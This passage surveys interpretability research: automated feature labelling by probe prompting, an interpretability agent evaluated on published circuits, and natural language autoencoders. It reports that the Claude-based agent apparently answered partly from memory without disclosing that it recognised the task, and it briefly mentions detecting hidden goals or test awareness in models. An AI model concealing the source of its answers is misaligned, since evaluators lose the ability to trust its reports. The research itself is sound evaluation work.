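Grouping and naming features by hand takes too long for more than a few prompts. Birardi and Paulo automated the work, and an early version of their method appeared in 2025 as *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*. A language model writes four or five short sentences related to the original prompt, and a program records where each feature is active in them. Fixed rules then group and name the features.

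One feature shows why the extra sentences help. In the Dallas prompt, it is most active on the word "is", so a researcher who saw only that prompt might label it a detector for that word. In the other sentences, it is also active on "the" and "as", but always just before the word "capital", so the program names it "Say (capital)".

Birardi and Paulo test the feature names by trying to change the model's answer from one state's capital to another's. They suppress the features named after the first state, its city and its capital, or some combination of these, and amplify the matching features for the second state. They compare the result with what happens when they use an equal number of random features spread over the same layers.

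| Answer to be swapped | Swaps tried | Success with named groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0% |
| Founder of a company with a given product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The named groups clearly contain features that matter for the answer, and the comparison with random features rules out that any equally large disturbance would have the same effect. But both columns show only the best result for each pair from a search over different settings, and some of the combinations include features that directly promote the new answer. If a swap succeeds only because the researchers amplified "Say (Austin)", it confirms that label but shows little about how the model gets from Dallas to Austin.

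The automatic groups changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states, the human-labelled groups did so for 38, and random features did so for none. Only the Dallas graph had human labels, so the features for the other 49 states came from the automatic procedure in both cases. The results suggest that the automatic groups for Dallas work about as well as the human ones. The random features came from a trained model, so comparing against them tests the labels but not the effect of training.

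### An agent that may already know the answer

Other researchers use AI agents to design the experiments as well as write the labels. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent from Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model, and gave it six circuits that people had already described in print. Most consist entirely of attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that separately select what to copy. One circuit uses eight attention heads to complete acronyms in GPT-2, an older model. The DAG graph takes the selections of such heads as given.

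The agent examined one component at a time. It proposed hypotheses, tested them by changing activations or writing new prompts, and then described what the component did. Another language model, GPT-5, judged which of the published descriptions each answer matched. The agent did not always agree with the published descriptions but came close enough to seem competitive. A simpler system, in which Claude interpreted a fixed set of results without designing experiments, did about as well.

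Haklay and colleagues then asked whether the agent had discovered anything. The best-known of the six circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". When they asked Claude about this circuit without providing any experimental results, it listed individual heads by layer and number, with their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. For another circuit, Claude guessed an explanation close to the published one.

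This would have been easy to miss, because Claude did not mention during its analysis that it recognised the task, and it mostly avoided the original paper's terms. Its answers were also imperfect, although it could recite the published ones.

To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results with shuffled ones:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

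An agent that only recited the answer from memory would do equally well at any α. Claude's accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so memory can't fully explain its performance. Below 0.7, its accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have been relying on memory there, or it may have picked out the real pattern despite the noise, perhaps because that pattern recurs across prompts while the shuffled part changes each time.

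Testing an agent on a circuit that nobody has described would prevent it from answering from memory, but the judge would have no published answer to compare with the agent's. Published answers aren't always reliable. Earlier research had labelled one head in a Pythia model a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. In 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time, so an agent that described this head more accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the label.

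Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions, so the size of the change can serve as a distance between them. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its score is:

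(b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.4 scores 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. For the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2, random groups averaged −0.28, the agent's groups 0.03 and the published groups 0.21. The agent's groups also scored higher than random ones on the other four circuits tested this way.

This is a null comparison for the grouping, and memory doesn't invalidate it because the score depends on the model, not on a published text. But the comparison doesn't test the descriptions, since an agent could group the right heads and still be wrong about what they do.

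### Descriptions that sound like explanations

A more recent method, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in ordinary English instead of using a dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced it at Anthropic in 2026. As Šekrst and Geld explain, it uses two modified copies of the model being studied. The first receives a list of activations and writes a few short phrases about it, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from those phrases alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to close reconstructions. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

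Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a state without explaining what the state does. In their example, a description says that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may be able to reconstruct the state from the first part alone. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

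The strongest evidence against this objection comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions. When a model was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. In another experiment, they edited a description so that even numbers were penalised rather than rewarded, and the model's choices changed.

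The words in a description can therefore correspond to something that affects behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this but argue that the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They also think the experiment with even numbers leaves open what the state is. The model would respond to the edit in the same way whether the state was a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or simply a tendency towards certain answers.

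Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted individual claims about the input text and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were noisy. False claims related to the text helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness to the right topic, and that true statements do well because they are usually closest. If the score strongly favoured the truth, the rate of invented details should have fallen during training, but it did not. None of the deleted claims was about the model's reasoning, which is what people most want to know.

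The fluency of the descriptions is not evidence of accuracy either, because the researchers first trained the writing copy on summaries by Claude and then penalised it for drifting from that style. The score itself does not require readable English, and the second copy could in principle learn to decode gibberish.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims, and checking any hypothesis by other means. In one case, they used an attribution graph to confirm that a model had repeated an earlier answer instead of using a tool's output. Šekrst and Geld agree with this advice but doubt that researchers can follow it where it matters most. When researchers suspect that a model has a hidden goal or knows it is being tested, they usually have no independent record of the truth. Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting the two parts of each description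 separately, and marking any claim about what a state does as a hypothesis until it has been tested with an intervention.
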